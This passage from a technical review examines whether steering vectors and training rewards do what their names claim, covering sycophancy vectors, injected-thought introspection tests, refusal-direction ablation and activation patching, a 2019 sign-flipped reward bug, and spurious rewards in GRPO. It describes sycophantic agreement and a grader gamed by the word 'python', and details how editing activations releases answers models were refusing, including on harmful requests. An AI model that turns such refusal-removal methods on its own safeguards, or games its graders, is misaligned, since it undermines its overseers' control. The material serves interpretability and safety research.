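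This is evidence against the reader's suggestion, but it is weaker than it looks. The experimenters made a matching vector for the script by comparing prompts that mentioned a script with prompts that had no note. Its cosine with the human vector was about 0.8, so about 90% of each vector's squared length lies along the direction midway between them. That shared direction probably represents being graded at all. If so, steering "away from the human" was mostly steering away from being graded. A better test would compare a human with some other non-machine reader while keeping the grading the same.

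### A sycophancy vector and its rivals

A targeted vector should have some advantage over vectors made for other purposes. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested this for sycophancy in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 labelled pairs of answers and subtracted it. They also took vectors for three critical roles (a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge) from a published collection and added those. The role vectors were made without sycophancy labels, but the researchers used sycophancy data to choose how strongly to apply them.

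The test questions came from a survey of philosophers' views. In each, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. The main measure was the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other. The table shows how much each intervention changed this difference. Negative numbers mean less sycophancy.

| Intervention | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
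|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic, added | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's advocate, added | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge, added | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Ten random vectors, added (average) | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Ten random vectors, subtracted (average) | −0.22 | −1.10 |

On average, the role vectors achieved 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The ranking of the two models reverses when the measure is how often the model picked the agreeing answer. On that measure, the role vectors achieved about 103% of the targeted reduction in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. On both measures, they had most of the targeted vector's effect even though they were nearly perpendicular to it, with cosines below 0.17.

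If a judge vector reduces agreement as much as a sycophancy vector does, the size of the effect is no evidence that the sycophancy vector is correctly named. The name could still be right, since there may be several ways to make a model less sycophantic. But we could as well call them both "disagreement vectors" until we find a test on which their effects differ. The name "sycophancy vector" describes how the researchers made the vector, and they would need further evidence to show that it also describes what the vector does.

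Kelkar and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that the vectors make the model disagree with everything, by giving Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. With the skeptic, judge or targeted vector, Qwen gave the correct fact all 16 times, as it did without steering. This is evidence against indiscriminate disagreement, but the test was small and a single unblinded AI reviewer graded the answers.

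In Gemma, subtracting the targeted vector had an effect about four standard deviations beyond that of the average random vector. In Qwen, the difference was only about one standard deviation, and the average random vector achieved 56% of the targeted effect. Random vectors reduced sycophancy in Qwen whether the researchers added or subtracted them. This may be because Qwen started with a strong preference for agreeing, so any disturbance that weakened its preferences would move the score towards zero.

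Kelkar and colleagues also steered the models towards three conformist roles, a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator. If role names predicted behaviour, this should have increased sycophancy. In Gemma, the changes were −0.05, +0.10 and +0.05, far smaller than those from the critical roles. Qwen had little room to become more sycophantic, so its results are weaker evidence. This is not a sign-flip test, because a peacekeeper vector isn't the negative of a skeptic vector. Gemma's judge vector was closer to its peacekeeper vector, with a cosine of 0.65, than to the vector for either of the other critical roles.

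The role names were also an unreliable guide to which way to steer in different models. Steering towards a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the researchers' tuning procedure selected steering *away* from both roles, which also reduced sycophancy.

### Detecting a thought or just answering "yes"

An intervention that changes a model's answer from "no" to "yes" may have made it more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey (2026) had to rule this out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey told Claude models that an experimenter might inject thoughts into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry". At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without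 an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

The vectors might have made the model say "yes" to any question, or made it less confident in saying "no". To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions to which the model normally answers "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not rise. Like cross-rule transfer, this control keeps the vector and the possible answers but changes the question.

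It matters how unrelated the control questions are. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had noticed the concept. Some questions are evidently easier to push towards "yes" than others, so some control questions should be about as easy to sway as the main question.

Another explanation is that the vector makes the model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to detect a thought about dust is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey tested this by telling the model it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still detected 18% of injections.

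Lindsey also subtracted concept vectors instead of adding them. At a somewhat higher strength, this led the model to report an injected thought about as often as adding them did. Random vectors had an effect only at a much larger size, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. With both reversed and random vectors, the words the model named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. So the vector's sign affects whether the model names the right concept, but not whether it notices an injection. Noticing reversed vectors doesn't count against the experiment, because a model that can detect unusual activity should detect it in either direction.

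### Controls for the sign and controls for the name

To check a vector's name, experimenters need controls on which the named concept and its rivals predict different results.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the vector | Both directions have the same effect | A different concept reverses |
| Add and subtract many random vectors of the same length | Any vector of this size does as much | A different meaningful concept is responsible |
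| Reassign the answer labels | The vector favours a letter or word | A concept related to the named one is responsible |
| Ask unrelated questions with the same possible answers | The vector favours one answer to everything | The push affects only similar questions |
| Steer with vectors for rival concepts | The rival explains the effect equally well | Nobody has tested the right rival |

The effects of random vectors can cancel out when averaged. If half of the vectors raise a score by 20 points and half lower it by 20, the average is zero, but every one of them would pass a sign-flip test. Experimenters should therefore calculate the content-dependent part of each random vector's effect and check whether the value for the real vector falls outside the range of those values.

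*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) combines several of these controls. For example, it accepts a vector for Paris only if adding it makes Paris-related words more likely relative to Tokyo-related ones, adding a separately built Tokyo vector does the reverse, and adding random vectors does neither. This is a stricter test than subtracting the Paris vector. If both city vectors represented "big city", they would make both sets of words more likely, and the difference in likelihood between the sets would hardly change.

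A rival interpretation can be simple to test. To check whether the analogy vector was just making explanations simpler, Xu applied it to creative-writing prompts that don't call for analogies. The answers contained more analogies and grew from 49 to 57 tokens on average, so the vector wasn't merely shortening or simplifying the text.

The measure shouldn't depend on the vector under test, but Gangloff's readout used the same concept vector as the steering. Steering raised the readout by 0.21 standard deviations without the judge detecting it. Inserting one sentence about the concept raised the readout by only 0.15, and the judge did detect that. Such a measure can therefore reverse with little change in what the text is about.

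The sign of an effect can depend on the kind of test. Gao and colleagues retested a published sycophancy vector on two Llama 2 models. Adding the vector lowered the sycophancy score by 0.48 on multiple-choice questions but raised it by 1.11 in free-form answers. The two scales differ, so only the signs are comparable. An experimenter who used only the multiple-choice score would have concluded that the vector had the wrong sign.

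## Is refusal a switch that works both ways?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that adding a single direction to a chat model's activations induces refusal and that removing it weakens refusal. These two operations are not inverses, as they would be for a switch. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusal, while ablating it tests whether refusal depends on it. Ablation sets the component along that direction to zero, and whether this turns refusal off depends on which values of the component correspond to not refusing.

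### Where "no refusal" sits

Ablation would be a natural way to remove refusal if a component of zero meant that there was no refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that nothing justifies this assumption. A network's usual level of a behaviour is rarely none, and its activations often lie far from zero. They therefore describe refusal with an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant. In one dimension, it is

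amount of refusal = (x − x₀) / L

where x is the activation's component along the refusal direction, x₀ is the average component when the model answers, and L is the distance from there to the average when it refuses. The amount is 0 at the answering average and 1 at the refusing average.

Suppose the component averages 2 when the model answers and 8 when it refuses, so L is 6. If the two cases are equally common, the overall mean is 5. The table shows what each of four operations does to three activations.

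| Operation | Refusing, at 8 | Refusing, at 9 | Answering, at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 6 | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| Ablate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflect around zero | −8 | −9 | −2 |
| Reflect around the mean | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Subtraction lowers every activation by the same amount. This moves the refusing average to the answering average, but it also pushes an activation that was already answering down to −4. Ablation sets all three activations to 0, where the amount of refusal is −1/3. Only reflection around the mean swaps refusing and answering. It also reverses the order of the activations, so one that was 1 above the refusing average ends up 1 below the answering average.

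Ablation can push an activation toward or away from answering, depending on where zero lies. If the averages were −2 for refusing and −8 for answering, ablation would move a refusing activation from −2 to 0, further from the answering average. Building the direction from texts that merely lack the behaviour doesn't solve this, since *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that the average for the absence of a concept can also be nonzero.

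Ablation subtracts an activation's component along a direction, and subtracting it twice reflects the activation around zero. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this reflection is the smallest change that reverses the linear link between activations and a concept, provided that the activations average zero and vary equally in all directions. If the average isn't zero, the smallest such change is a reflection around the mean.

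A reflection changes both classes, which may be more than the experimenter wants. Gaintseva and colleagues used one to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL. The images' similarity to "motorcycle" rose from 49.1 to 69.5 on prompts for a horse, but fell from 70.7 to 52.9 on prompts for a motorcycle, because the same operation turned motorcycles into horses.

In a sign-flip test, the inverse of adding a refusal direction is still subtracting it. The zero-point problem affects comparisons between addition and ablation. In the example, adding the direction moves an answering activation by +6, while ablating it moves a refusing activation by −8. This difference in size alone could produce unequal effects.

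Marshall and colleagues show that the choice of zero can matter. In a recurrent language model, ablation produced nonsense, but an edit that measured refusal from a better reference point produced coherent text. Across the ten models they tested, the corrected edit also made refusal depend more on the setting and less on whether the prompt was harmful. The prompt still had some influence, so the zero point doesn't fully explain refusal. Torop and colleagues also found that some refusal vectors have the wrong sign, which a better zero point doesn't correct.

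### Refusal can look symmetric or lopsided

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closest to a proper sign-flip test of refusal in *EmoRSS*, which studies why models refuse harmless requests. They pushed activations towards and away from refusal by equal amounts on the same harmless requests, and counted any reply without a substantive answer as a refusal.

Llama-3.1-8B refused 18.2% of the time without steering, 32.8% when steered towards refusal and 3.7% when steered away from it. The content-dependent part of the effect is 14.6 percentage points and the shared part is zero. Random controls changed the rate by at most about 4 points. In Qwen3-8B, steering towards refusal raised the rate from 5.7% to 12.5%, and steering away lowered it to 3.7%. The increase was about three times as large as the decrease, but the rate could have fallen by at most 5.7 points.

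The exact match in Llama is partly a coincidence of the scale, because in log-odds the decrease was 1.8 and the increase only 0.8. Miao and colleagues also measured how strongly each model favoured refusal words over compliance words as the first word of its reply, which is a kind of log-odds. This score changed by +0.85 and −0.87 in Llama and by +1.10 and −1.00 in Qwen. Modest pushes in opposite directions therefore had nearly equal and opposite effects on the first word in both models, although the effects on complete replies were less even.

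These results came from a direction that combined several refusal-related features. A single refusal direction had little more effect than the random controls. Models also differ in how strongly they respond. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions raised refusal strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and less in Gemma.

With larger interventions, refusal often looks easier to cause than to remove. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with crimes or declining an incomplete request, and tested each in three models. In 30 of the 33 cases, adding the direction made the model refuse at least 90% of requests, whether harmful or harmless. Removing a single direction usually left most refusals in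 place. The ordinary vector that Bao and colleagues tested in Llama was also far better at causing refusals than at suppressing them.

Part of this difference may be due to the strength of the intervention. Joad and colleagues chose strengths for addition that would produce refusal at least 90% of the time, whereas ablation has no strength to increase. The model's structure could also produce such a difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with logic gates. Suppose a model refuses if it detects danger *or* missing information. Switching on either signal would cause a refusal, but if both were on, switching off one would not stop it. If refusal required both signals, switching off either would stop it, but switching on only one would not cause it.

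Both circuits depend entirely on the content of their signals, yet neither responds symmetrically when an experimenter changes one signal at a time. A one-way effect can therefore come from how a model combines its signals. It can also come from the experimental method, so an experimenter needs a comparison task where the same method could produce effects in both directions.

### The same question, answered and withheld

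*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison, with symmetry as the null hypothesis: if a small edit makes a model give an answer it was withholding, the matching reverse edit should make it withhold the answer again.

Qwen2.5-7B was given questions with two options, A and B. Each prompt had two versions, one with an instruction to answer with the letter and the other with an instruction to withhold the answer for safety reasons and write a fixed refusal word. Both versions had the same question, option order and number of tokens, so every position in one run had a counterpart in the other.

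The model still represented the answer when it refused. A linear probe on its activations from the refusing run identified the correct option perfectly, although the model never gave it.

Liu and colleagues used activation patching, in which they recorded the activations at one layer and position in one run and copied them over those in the other run. Copying from the answering run to the refusing run tests whether the patch can release the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it can restore refusal. This isn't strictly a sign-flip test, because the two copies start from different states. It has the advantage that the model produced every copied activation itself.

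The first measure was how often the correct letter outscored the wrong one at the end of the prompt. Copying the last position from the answering run gave 1.00 across a range of late layers, while the reverse copy gave 0.50. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to restore suppression and call the difference a "locality gap".

The 0.50 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the refusing run also scores 0.50 without any intervention. A model that is about to refuse would not be expected to favour the correct letter, so a completely successful reverse copy would give 0.50 too. The measure is also puzzling in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reverse copy gave 0.00. At face value, this means the correct letter never won, which looks like strong suppression.

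The models' outputs are easier to interpret. Copying one position from the answering run raised the rate of correct answers from 0 to 100%, although half of the outputs also contained a refusal phrase. The reverse copy lowered the rate from 100% to 50%, 34% or 0%, depending on the layer, but never produced a refusal.

Copying more positions did bring refusals back. The table shows the result of copying from the refusing run to the answering run at the layer where this worked best.

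| Positions copied, counting back from the end | Correct answers | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 17% | 66% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

Copying three positions produced explicit refusals 84% of the time. Copying a fourth undid the effect completely, and Liu and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. At a later layer, copying three positions stopped every answer but produced refusals only 17% of the time. Restoring refusal therefore depends on the combination of positions copied and the layer.

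The three positions are the marker that opens the model's turn, the word "assistant" and a line break, so they contain no words from the question or the instruction. The model may gather information about how to respond at these positions before it starts writing, but the experiments don't identify that information. Copying the output of any single attention head had no effect on refusal, nor did copying only the attention output or only the output of the layer's other main component.

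### A control that does reverse

Liu and colleagues checked whether copying activations always works better in one direction by replacing the instruction to refuse with an instruction to give the wrong option. They kept the questions, the answer format and the copying procedure the same.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of this instruction reversed equally well in both directions. Copying one position from the run that gave the correct answer always restored the correct letter, and copying the other way always restored the wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B came close, with 83% and 100% respectively in the written outputs. With the refusal instruction, copying made the same model release the answer 100% of the time but refuse only 17% of the time, so the asymmetry doesn't come from the method alone.

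The control doesn't isolate refusal, though. The prompt offers both the correct and wrong letters as answers, but not the refusal word. It could be hard to make a model write anything outside the choices it was given. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this with instructions to write "C", "PASS", "NONE" or "SKIP". Copying one position released the correct answer every time, as it did for refusal. But they didn't test whether copying one position could restore a word like "PASS". If it couldn't, the asymmetry would have little to do with refusal itself.

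Another control suggests that output length matters. The model had to answer with a full sentence beginning with A or B. The first letter reversed symmetrically, but the exact sentence did not. Copies restored the sentence with the wrong letter 100% of the time and the one with the correct letter only 17% of the time, so asymmetry can occur without refusal. But length alone can't explain the refusal result, because here the instruction that overrode the normal answer was the easier one to restore.

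### The average difference is a poor dial

Copying replaces a whole activation, whereas a steering vector adds the same change to the activations for every prompt. Liu and colleagues made such a vector by averaging the activation differences between refusing and answering runs over 256 matched pairs, which covered four subject areas and four wordings of the refusal instruction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average direction accounted for 84 to 89% of the squared length of the differences, depending on the layer. If adding or subtracting a single vector could increase or decrease refusal, this one would be an obvious candidate.

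Adding the vector at a strength of 0.5, or half the average difference, stopped all correct answers, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at a strength of 2. In the one-dimensional example, where answering is at 2 and refusing is at 8, a strength of 0.5 would move an answering activation to 5, halfway to refusing. A strength of 2 would move it to 14, well past the point where the model normally refuses.

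Experimenters need to count answers, refusals and outputs that are neither separately. If they counted only correct answers, they would conclude that half the average difference was enough to switch refusal on, and if they counted only refusals, that the vector was weak.

The table compares the models, using the best result for each. The middle columns are for copying one position and refer to written outputs.

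| Model | Answers released | Refusals restored | Adding the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | Causes refusal at high strength |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 17% | Causes refusal at one layer |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% | Causes refusal at one layer |
| Gemma-4, two sizes | 100% | 0% | Does not cause refusal |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 0% | No effect |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | No effect |

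The larger Qwen models show that a clear direction doesn't necessarily give any control. The average direction accounted for 72 to 81% of the squared length in the 14-billion-parameter model and 88 to 91% in the 32-billion-parameter one, yet neither adding nor removing it changed what the models wrote. This differs from asymmetry because neither sign had an effect, and it may depend on where the experimenters intervened. In the largest model, copying activations did nothing at the layers first tested, but at deeper layers it restored the model's preference for the correct letter. Adding or removing the direction might also have worked better there.

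### Refusing on instruction

The models in the A/B task withheld harmless answers because the prompt told them to. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of refusal differs from the kind that comes from safety training. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction could both induce refusal and suppress refusals of harmful requests. When the models were instructed to refuse any request, even five directions together did not reliably control refusal. Removing all five had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Directions taken from safety refusals also did little to suppress instructed refusals.

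Liu and colleagues may have found an asymmetry in how models obey an instruction to refuse, and it may not apply to how they respond to dangerous requests. Wang and colleagues controlled safety refusals in both directions, but they tested only two fairly small models and compared addition with ablation, so their result isn't evidence of mirror symmetry either.

Liu and colleagues also ran a less controlled check with harmful requests for speeches, discussion threads and blog posts. They kept the 66 of 108 candidate prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B refused and answered consistently enough to compare. At the earliest of three layers, copying activations turned refusal into an answer in 64% of cases and restored refusal in 45%. At the later two, it still produced an answer in about 60% of cases but restored refusal in at most 2%. The asymmetry therefore extends beyond multiple-choice questions, but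 its size depends heavily on the layer. Because the prompts were selected for consistency, the percentages don't estimate how often this would happen with harmful requests in general.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and colleagues developed their prompts and chose their layers on that model, so some differences between model families may reflect how well these choices suit each model.

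They suggest that the asymmetry comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Training that rewards or corrects whole responses might spread the instructions to refuse across many positions while leaving the model's knowledge of the answer intact. Releasing the answer would then require only one local change, while rebuilding the refusal would require several. They propose testing this by comparing two versions of the same base model, one trained only on example responses and the other also trained with reinforcement learning, but have not yet done so.

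## Does a reward teach what it pays for?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a coding error at OpenAI that accidentally produced half of a sign-flip test. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a happier tone. Paid labellers picked the most positive of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring continuations more likely. During one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers were asleep, and by the time they discovered the problem, training had finished and the model wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

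### What the 2019 bug reversed

The model was trained to maximise a score with two terms:

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it. The second term, called the KL penalty, costs the model points for drifting away from the original model's language. Reversing all of R would pay the model for drifting, which usually produces gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues don't show the faulty code, but their account makes sense if the second reversal cancelled the first for the penalty alone:

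−r − β log(π / ρ)

The model was then rewarded for text that the reward model scored badly, while the penalty still kept its language natural. The fluency came from the penalty, not the sign of the reward. In a related experiment without the penalty, a correctly signed reward for positive sentiment produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

Reversing the reward for positive sentiment produced explicit text rather than sad text because the labellers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or offensive continuations as strongly negative, even those with a positive attitude. So the reward, though named for positive sentiment, also penalised explicit content.

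The mathematics shows why training on the inverted reward made explicit text common so quickly. The best possible model gives each text a probability proportional to ρ·exp(r/β) under the correct reward and ρ·exp(−r/β) under the inverted one. Suppose β is 0.5, ordinary text scores 0, and explicit text scores −5 and makes up 1 in 1,000 of the original model's continuations. The correct reward divides the odds of explicit text by about 22,000, so it practically disappears. The inverted reward multiplies those odds by the same amount, which makes 96% of the output explicit. It would multiply the odds of mildly sad text, with a score of −1, by only about 7.

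The correct reward lowers the share of explicit text by only 0.1 percentage points because of an extreme floor effect, while the inverted reward raises it by 96 points.

The penalty couldn't prevent this. For the sentiment models, the researchers adjusted β to keep the average drift at 10 nats (a nat is a unit of information). That much drift is enough to restrict a model's output to a kind of text that originally made up only 1 in 22,000 of its continuations.

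The bug is good evidence that the reward's content mattered. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labellers preferred the correctly trained sentiment model to the original 88% of the time, while the inverted reward produced text that deserved the lowest possible rating under the same instructions. A generic disturbance would not produce both results. But the inverted run was a single accident with no published scores, so we can't separate the effects that depended on the reward's content from those that both rewards share.

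### Why negating a reward doesn't reverse the training

Most of the newer experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and compares them with each other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give the formula for an answer's advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

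Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of four answers is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Negating the rewards, or swapping the 0s and 1s, reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size, so the correct answer gets −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58.

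But GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of answers, and it limits how far they can go. Let q be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The token contributes

min(qA, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" replaces any q outside the range with the nearest end of it. A common value for ε is 0.2. If A is positive, the upward push on the token stops once q exceeds 1.2. If A is negative, the downward push stops once q falls below 0.8.

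These limits can affect rewards and penalties differently. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 before the upper limit applied, which is impossible, so a reward can keep pushing it up to 1, while a penalty stops pushing it down at 0.72. For a token at 0.05, the limits are 0.06 and 0.04, and both can apply. A reward and its negation therefore produce exactly opposite updates at the start of a batch, but not necessarily after that.

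Something similar happens with swapped preference pairs in DPO, which has no separate grader. *FlipGuard* (2024) describes its reward as implicit, because it is defined by the model in training and a reference copy. With the loss −log σ(βD), each training step moves the weights in proportion to

βσ(−βD)·∇D

where ∇D is the direction that raises D fastest. Swapping the labels changes this to −βσ(βD)·∇D. Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so D is 0 and both values of σ are ½. The first steps are therefore exact opposites. After that, the two models have different weights, so ∇D is no longer the same for both and their paths diverge.

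Opposite training steps can have a shared effect. Suppose the chosen answer has a probability of 60%, the rejected answer 30% and all other answers 10%. If training raises the chosen answer's logit by 1 and lowers the rejected answer's by 1, the probabilities become 89%, 6% and 5%. If it does the reverse, they become 19%, 72% and 9%. The other answers lose probability both times, although neither set of labels covers them. In a real model, the other answers can also gain probability while both labelled answers become less likely.

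### Wrong answers are not the opposite of right ones

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-Math models improved when trained with incorrect or random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics questions and changed only the rule for awarding rewards. The experiments used several different rewards, which people often confuse when they say that a model improves even when the reward is backwards. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and the model's most common answer is 15.

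| Model's answer | Correct-answer reward | Negated reward | Wrong-answer reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Coin flip |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Coin flip |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Coin flip |
| No answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | Coin flip |

A truly negated reward goes to every kind of failure, including gibberish, while the wrong-answer reward goes only to one plausible answer per question. Shao and colleagues obtained these answers by sampling the model's responses and keeping the questions where the most common answer was wrong. To earn this reward, the model still has to work through the problem and state an answer that a program can find. The researchers suspect that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them is mostly sound. Some of the answers labeled wrong may be right. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic graders,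 cites a different study that built labels from a model's wrong answers and found that 16.4% of them were correct.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers added 24.1, and random rewards added 21.4. Rewarding any answer in the required box, whether right or wrong, added 13.8. The correct-answer and wrong-answer rewards have a lot of content in common, so it would be a mistake to treat them as inverses. Doing so would put the content-dependent part at only 2.5 points and the shared part at 26.6.

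The comparison with random rewards is cleaner because random rewards don't depend on which answers are correct. The extra 7.7 points from correct-answer rewards are therefore a rough estimate of what correctness added on this benchmark.

Shao and colleagues also ran a true negation, though they didn't describe it as one. They tested random rewards with different probabilities of being 1, including 0.7 and 0.3. These two rewards are inverses, because swapping the 0s and 1s turns one into the other. Both eventually raised accuracy by about 15 to 20 points. Since the rewards had no content to reverse, the improvement must be a shared effect.

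In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a truly negated correctness reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems that could not have appeared in its earlier training. Correct rewards improved performance steadily, random rewards made training unstable, and the negated reward made performance collapse quickly, so the reward's content clearly mattered. The collapse alone doesn't prove that the model learned to prefer errors, because performance would also collapse if the model stopped producing usable answers.

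They report that random and wrong-answer rewards again raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, but they don't report a result for the negated reward. The arithmetic test also differed in its answers and its scoring. The answers often had many decimal places, so Wu and colleagues used a graded reward that gave closer answers a higher score, instead of only 0 or 1. The contrast between the two settings therefore can't be attributed entirely to whether the model had seen the problems before.

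### Why would random rewards help?

Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code. Before this training, it did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but 28.0% fits the overall score.) Training with any of the bad rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

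They then tested the habit directly by making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered accuracy by 19.4 points in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and by 21.6 points in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for including the word "python" made it write code in over 99% of its answers after only 20 training steps, and its accuracy also rose.

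The model learned exactly the rewarded behavior, and its mathematics improved as a side effect. Training on a reward can also make a model less accurate. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment with arithmetic tasks in which the grader wrongly accepted any answer containing "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for an accurate grader.

Python can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues gave each reward only to answers without Python, the box reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500 and still helped, though less, on harder benchmarks. They suggest that training might also encourage other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that bad rewards could help a Llama model too, but only on two kinds of logic task. Which habits help may therefore depend on the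 task as well as the model.

#### A bias in the training algorithm

If rewards are random, a useful habit is as likely to be penalised as rewarded. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping explains why training would still strengthen it.

Without clipping, the random pushes on a token average to zero. With clipping, a token above its upper limit gets only downward pushes, and a token below its lower limit gets only upward ones. Clipping therefore pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities. But a token that starts at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping can only correct it upwards. Over many updates, this should favour whatever the model already does most often.

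When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance. The February 2026 revision of their paper includes this explanation in its abstract.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model and nearly the same settings, and got the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary random pushes were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

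The calculation compares the average sizes of the pushes, which doesn't tell us which matters more in the end. Random pushes largely cancel out over time, while a small push that always goes the same way adds up. The conflicting experiments are a stronger reason for doubt. Both teams saw large differences between runs without clipping, so a few runs on each side can't settle the question.

Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the model's answers less varied. But accuracy improved both in runs where the answers became less varied and in runs where they became more varied, so greater confidence alone can't explain the gains.

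#### Stronger models

Their own explanation is that strong models have less to lose from random rewards. Suppose the model writes G answers to a question and c of them are correct. They define damage as the total advantage that correct answers would have received from an accurate reward, minus what they received from the random one. On average, this is

c(G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the average damage is 4 if 8 are correct and about 0.9 if 15 are correct. A strong model should therefore train more smoothly.

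This theory can explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but it doesn't explain why they would improve, because nothing in it pushes them towards correct answers. The formula for the average damage is also the formula for the total advantage that an accurate reward would give the correct answers, so random rewards destroy all of the useful signal on average, however strong the model is. The damage is just as small if only 1 of the 16 answers is correct, because there was little signal to destroy.

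The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Without clipping, a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less than the 7B model, and the 7B model made no clear progress when trained on harder problems. So random rewards can help models outside the Qwen family, and they don't always help Qwen models much.

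#### Memorised problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 benchmark, so they gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer problems in LiveMathBench, Qwen completed none exactly and answered only 2% correctly. These results are hard to explain without memorisation.

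Random rewards might then make the model more likely to recall answers it has already memorised. Results from Shao and colleagues on two sets of competition problems fit this explanation. On problems from 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On problems from 2025, written after the model's training data was collected, random and wrong-answer rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

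*Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines the model's internal mechanisms and argues that this training switches it from reasoning to memorised shortcuts. However, its tests assume that every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked into the training data. Some of those correct answers could reflect better reasoning, so the choice of questions partly assumes the conclusion.

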